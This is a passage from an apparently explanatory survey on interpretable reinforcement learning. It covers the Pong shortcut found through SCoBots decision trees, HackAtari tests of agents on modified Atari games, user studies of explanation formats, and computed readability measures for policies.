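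This difference doesn't prove that readable structure prevents an agent from learning such tasks, because the companies behind the largest networks have spent far more on computing than the researchers who build readable agents. Delfosse and colleagues trained SCoBots on a single consumer graphics card, and Shindo and colleagues used one data-centre GPU. A fair test would give a readable agent and a plain network the same large computing budget on a task with hundreds of kinds of objects.

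There is also little evidence on practical use. The papers on SCoBots, NUDGE, INSIGHT and BlendRL report experiments in games and simulators but no large-scale deployment. Acharya and colleagues wrote in 2023 that combinations of neural and symbolic reinforcement learning needed more research before they would suit uses such as healthcare, finance and computer networks.

Self-attention is the exception. It had already helped Zambaldi and colleagues' agent in Box-World, and it is the central operation of the *transformer*, the type of network used in today's language models. A transformer stacks many layers of attention and learns from data which parts of its input to relate, so nobody has to write predicates or templates for each new task.

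The same property makes a large transformer hard to interpret. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads computes up to 32 × 32 × 1,000² ≈ 1 billion attention weights for a text of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words). None of these weights has a label, so researchers have to explain such a model with post-hoc methods, as they do for any other plain deep network.

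## Do the explanations give the agent's real reasons, and do people understand them?

Making an agent readable is worthwhile only if its explanations are true and people can use them, which need separate tests. Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by changing whatever it names as the reason for an action and checking whether the agent behaves differently. Testing usability requires human participants, whom the explanation should help to predict what the agent will do, correct its mistakes, or trust it only as much as it deserves.

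An explanation can give the agent's real reasons without being easy to understand, and vice versa. Bastani and colleagues' decision tree for Atari Pong is itself the policy, so it is perfectly faithful, but few people could use its hundreds of tests to predict a game. A heat map takes seconds to read but can mislead people about the agent's reasons, as happened in Pong.

### The shortcut in Pong

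In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and scores when the ball gets past the other paddle. The final score ranges from −21 to 21. Delfosse and colleagues trained plain deep networks to play it well and computed heat maps, called importance maps, for their decisions. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, so a viewer would conclude that the agents tracked everything that matters in the game.

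The researchers also trained SCoBots, whose decision trees test named relations between objects. In the tree for Pong, the decision they examined depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles, and the agent largely ignored the ball.

This strategy works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball up and down with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, sampled every ten frames, and found a correlation of 0.996 between the vertical positions of the ball and the opponent's paddle. An agent that lines up with the opponent is therefore nearly always lined up with the ball too. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable cue.

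They then tested the explanation on two changed versions of the game. In one, the opponent is invisible but keeps playing. In the other, LazyEnemy, the opponent stops moving after returning the ball, so its position no longer indicates the ball's height when the agent needs that information. With the opponent hidden, both the plain networks and the SCoBots agents fell to the level of random play, which scores about −20.7 in the ordinary game.

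The importance maps correctly marked the opponent's paddle as important, but they also marked the ball and did not show how the agent used either object. The tree described only the SCoBots agent, so it cannot be used to prove anything about the plain networks, but it suggested what to test. LazyEnemy is a better test than hiding the opponent because every object still looks normal. With the opponent hidden, a network may play badly simply because the screen looks unfamiliar.

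To remove the shortcut, Delfosse and colleagues deleted the opponent from the list of objects and trained the agent again.

| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 16.4 | random level |
| SCoBots with all objects | 17.2 | random level |
| SCoBots without the opponent | 17.5 | still able to play |

The retrained agent won points with steep shots that are hard for the opponent to reach. A reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball also produced agents that did not rely on the opponent.

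The scores in ordinary Pong did not reveal the shortcut, since the agents with and without it differ by only 0.3 points. Reading the tree was not quite enough either, because someone had to find it odd that a Pong player watches the other paddle, and then study the opponent's movements to discover why this worked. In a less familiar game, a reader might have accepted the same kind of test in the tree as good strategy.

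Agents also learn shortcuts of this kind in games other than Pong. Delfosse and colleagues mention CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When other researchers moved the coin, the agents ignored it and ran to the end.

### Games made easier

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* extended the Pong test to many games with HackAtari, a program that changes Atari games by overwriting values in their memory. To create LazyEnemy, for example, it keeps resetting the opponent to its previous position while the ball is moving towards the agent.

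Most of the changes make a game easier or alter only its appearance. An agent that fails at an easier game probably never learned the skill its score seemed to show, whereas one that fails at a harder game may lack the skill that game requires.

The researchers checked with people that the games really were easier. They recruited participants online and assigned each of them one of 15 games. Each person practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes, and then played a changed version for 15 minutes. They received £7 and a bonus of up to £3 for high scores. Of the 160 people who completed the study, 128 remained in the analysis after the researchers excluded those who had stopped playing or had technical problems. (One passage of the paper gives the number as 134.)

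The agents had trained only on the original games, most of them for 200 million frames, and could not learn during the test. The table shows typical scores before and after the change for people and two plain networks, PPO and IMPALA. IMPALA gathers experience from many copies of a game at once.

| Game | Change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | cars stand still | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
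| Frostbite | ice floes lined up and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo | no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Seaquest | no enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
| Boxing | agent's boxer is red | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout | paddle and ball are red | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Pong | LazyEnemy | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
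| Ms. Pac-Man | different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

People improved in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars but also raised the rewards, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers suggest that the Ms. Pac-Man players were tired or had learned routes that did not fit the new maze.

The plain networks lost most of their scores in most games. In Freeway, PPO could hardly get the chicken across the road once the traffic had stopped. In LazyEnemy, five of the six plain networks scored between −13 and −18, which confirms the Pong result with agents from several sources. IMPALA was the exception, so it probably relied much less on the opponent.

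The comparison somewhat favors people, who could keep learning during their 15 minutes with the changed game and always played it last, after the most practice. They also had more room to improve, since many were still poor players of the original. These advantages may explain part of their gains, but they don't explain why PPO's score fell from 13,525 to zero in a version of Kangaroo without dangers.

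A fall in score also shows only that the agent depended on something the change removed or altered, not which cue it was using. In Boxing, PPO lost its whole advantage when its own boxer turned red. It may have recognised the boxer by brightness, or the new picture may have disrupted its vision in some other way. A readable policy helps narrow down what to change next.

### Whether readable structure prevents shortcuts

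The same study tested SCoBots and other agents that receive objects instead of raw pixels. Across about 30 changed versions of 17 games, SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, about 20%. In nine of the 15 games that people also played, the versions with decision trees lost less than 30%.

Colour changes hardly affected the agents with object input, partly because the software that reads the objects from the game's memory still labels a red boxer as the player. When the rules changed instead, all these agents did much worse in most games.

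A readable policy can therefore reveal a shortcut without preventing the agent from learning it. Training reinforces whatever earns points, and relying on the opponent's paddle earned points for both the tree and the network. In Blüml and colleagues' Pong experiment, the agent with a readable list of objects relied on the opponent even more heavily than the agent with the full image. The shortcut disappeared from SCoBots only when a person removed the concept it relied on or changed the reward.

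HackAtari concludes that agents need more human-like structure than a list of objects. It points out that people understand how objects move and what causes what, break tasks into smaller goals, and reason about what other players want. A player who understands that cars are dangerous because they move knows at once what to do when they stop. The paper argues that adding such structure is a better way to make agents act for the right reasons than more computing power or longer training.

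In their own results, IMPALA is a strong counterexample. It has no objects, rules or concepts, yet its average score on the changed games stayed above that of professional game testers. It stayed ahead despite losing more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games that people played, because it often started far above the human level. In Breakout, for example, it lost three quarters of its score and still had 76 points, while the professionals averaged 30.5.

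The count of ten depends partly on the researchers' decision to subtract the score of random play from both results when measuring the loss. In Bowling, IMPALA's raw score rose from 45 to 62, but random play scored 90 in the changed game, so IMPALA got worse by this measure.

SCoBots kept the largest share of their original performance, and IMPALA stood out for how well it played after the changes. Relative loss cannot rank the two, since an agent that starts with a low score can keep all of it and still play badly. The researchers suggest that IMPALA's training method made it robust, though its network may also have contributed. According to the main text, only IMPALA used a more complex network, but the appendix describes the PPO network as IMPALA-style too, so the study does not establish which feature was responsible.

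### Tests with human readers

The participants in the HackAtari study played games and never saw an explanation, so the study did not test whether people understand an agent. Many papers on readable agents have not tested this either. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticized an earlier method for learning decision trees for this omission. The method's developers presented trees as easier to interpret than black boxes, but without human experiments it was unclear how much easier they were.

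One direct test is to show people a policy and a situation, and ask what the agent will do. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) did this with policies for balancing a pole on a cart. Participants saw a decision tree, a decision list (a series of if-then tests in a fixed order) or a small neural network, predicted the action in five sample states, and then rated how interpretable and usable the policy was. The researchers expected people to find the tree and the list easier to interpret and quicker to use. Their network had no activation functions, which made it far simpler than the networks that play Atari games, so the comparison probably understates how hard an ordinary network is to follow.

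*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports a larger study with 231 paid online participants, who received a policy as a tree, a program, a text or a modified text.

| What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Prediction, all participants | people simulated the agent's decisions more accurately with trees |
| Prediction, participants with little computer science experience | modified text worked better than the tree or the program |
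| Perceived usefulness | people rated modified text above the tree and the program |
| Ease of use | people rated the tree and both texts above the program |

People found text more useful, although trees generally gave them a more accurate understanding of the agent. Researchers who only ask people which explanation they like could therefore recommend the wrong one. Novices, however, predicted better from modified text, so the best form also depended on the reader. Whether participants described themselves as visual or verbal learners made no significant difference.

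Other studies rely on opinion alone. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* asked 19 AI experts which of four kinds of Pong policy was the most interpretable. Ji and colleagues asked 30 participants which attention-based explanations they preferred. Neither result shows that participants could predict the agent's next move, and AI experts may find a program much easier to read than a doctor or a traffic engineer would.

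These studies also leave out much of the research on readable policies. Saulières's survey lists 27 papers that express policies as decision trees, 14 that use rules and 8 that use programs. The experiments above compared trees, lists, programs and text. None of them tested logical rules with variables, which people can misread if they don't know conventions such as DERRL's.

Most of the evidence on correcting agents comes from the people who built them. Delfosse and colleagues read the Pong tree, recognised the problem and removed the opponent, and they knew exactly which settings to change. This shows that an expert can repair a SCoBots agent. A further study would need to establish whether someone who had not designed the system could do the same, and how often they would delete a concept the agent needs.

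Trust is the hardest of the three uses to test. Bekkemoen describes trust, in one sense, as a person's willingness to let the system decide for them. More trust is not always better, since the importance maps in Pong would have increased people's trust in agents that did not deserve it. An experiment could have participants read the trees of the two SCoBots agents that scored 17.2 and 17.5, then choose which agent to rely on when the opponent behaves differently. If the trees help, most people should choose the agent that cannot see the opponent. The studies above measured prediction, preference and intention to use, which do not show whether explanations help people choose the right agent to rely on.

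### Measuring readability without people

Studies with people are slow and expensive, and their results may apply only to the readers and tasks involved. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes two measurements that a computer can make. It uses the time a policy needs to compute one action as a proxy for a person's effort in working through a single decision, and the policy's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it.

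Both numbers depend heavily on how the policy is programmed. A network can do thousands of multiplications at once on specialised hardware, while a tree may run one test at a time. To make the policies comparable, Kohler and colleagues *unfold* them, rewriting each one as a plain Python program that carries out every operation in sequence.

They give an example from MountainCar, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it can climb out. With position p and velocity v, the unfolded policy calculates three scores and takes the action with the highest:

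- push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- do nothing: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

Suppose the car is near the bottom of the valley, at p = −0.5, and moving right at v = 0.02. The scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the policy pushes right. If the car is moving left at the same speed, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so the policy pushes left. A person can do this arithmetic in a minute or two. The policy pushes in the direction the car is already moving, but the formulas don't state this reason, so the reader has to work it out from examples.

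Kohler and colleagues produced about 40,000 such policies by training simple models to imitate existing deep networks. The models were linear formulas, decision trees, *oblique* trees (whose tests can combine several inputs) and very small neural networks. The tasks ranged from pole balancing to simulated robots and four Atari games with object lists as input.

Before unfolding, small and large policies of the same type had nearly the same measurements. This contradicts user studies, where people found larger trees harder. After unfolding, the ranking depended on the measure. Trees computed single actions faster than networks, but networks could take up less space than trees with a similar number of parameters.

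No type of policy best balanced reward and readability on every task. A small network did so in a lunar-landing task, and a tree did in Pong. Simpler policies did not always get less reward, and in Pong only the relatively simple ones reached the target score. But in Seaquest, where the object list contains 180 numbers, none of the policies succeeded. The number of inputs was also the best predictor of how long a good policy took to compute.

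Kohler and colleagues also timed a program that proves properties of small networks, such as that a lander close to the ground never pushes itself downwards. They generated 500 random properties per task. The proofs took longer for networks that were larger or slower to run, so size and running time also give some indication of how easily a computer can verify a policy.

Neither measurement accounts for meaning. Renaming `s[1]` to `velocity` makes the program easier to understand but several bytes longer. A Pong tree that follows the opponent could score as well as one that follows the ball. Kohler and colleagues confirmed that their rankings resemble those of earlier user studies, but did not test their own policies on readers. The measurements can help researchers choose which policies to show people, but they can't replace that step.

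### When a tree or rule set is too large

A common measure of a tree's size is its number of nodes. Kohler and colleagues object that this number alone doesn't measure how hard a decision is to follow, because a reader follows only one branch. A balanced tree with 128 end points contains 127 tests, but each decision takes only seven. A reader can therefore follow a single action easily, even though reading the whole tree would be tedious.

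Bastani and colleagues' trees show that a tree's total size can far exceed the number of tests needed for one decision. Their Atari Pong tree has 769 nodes, 385 of them end points, and would need about nine tests per decision if it were perfectly balanced. Their tree for a running robot has 9,757 nodes, yet a balanced version would need only 12 or 13 tests. Someone investigating a single mistake could follow the path through either tree, but checking whether the agent ever relies on a shortcut would mean reading hundreds or thousands of branches.

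An agent also makes many decisions in a row. Delfosse and colleagues estimate that a point in Pong takes about 60 steps, so a game of 21 points lasts about 1,260 steps. At nine tests per step, following the whole game by hand would take more than 11,000 tests. Kohler and colleagues raise this as a difference between explaining agents and explaining classifiers, and suggest that future measures should cover whole episodes. In some tasks, however, a poor policy makes the episode longer, and it would score as less readable on such a measure for that reason alone.

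Rule sets have a similar problem if several rules can apply at once. NUDGE weighs its rules against each other, so two rules may together outweigh a third that looks decisive.

Researchers can shrink a tree by replacing several tests with one. The tree programs in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* use oblique tests, which can compare the positions of two objects in a single step. Kohler and colleagues cite user studies in which people found ordinary trees easier to understand than models built on equations, including oblique trees. A test such as "the ball is above the paddle" is an exception because it combines two numbers into a relation people already know. A test that subtracted one object's height from another's horizontal position would shrink the tree just as much, but readers wouldn't recognise the relation.
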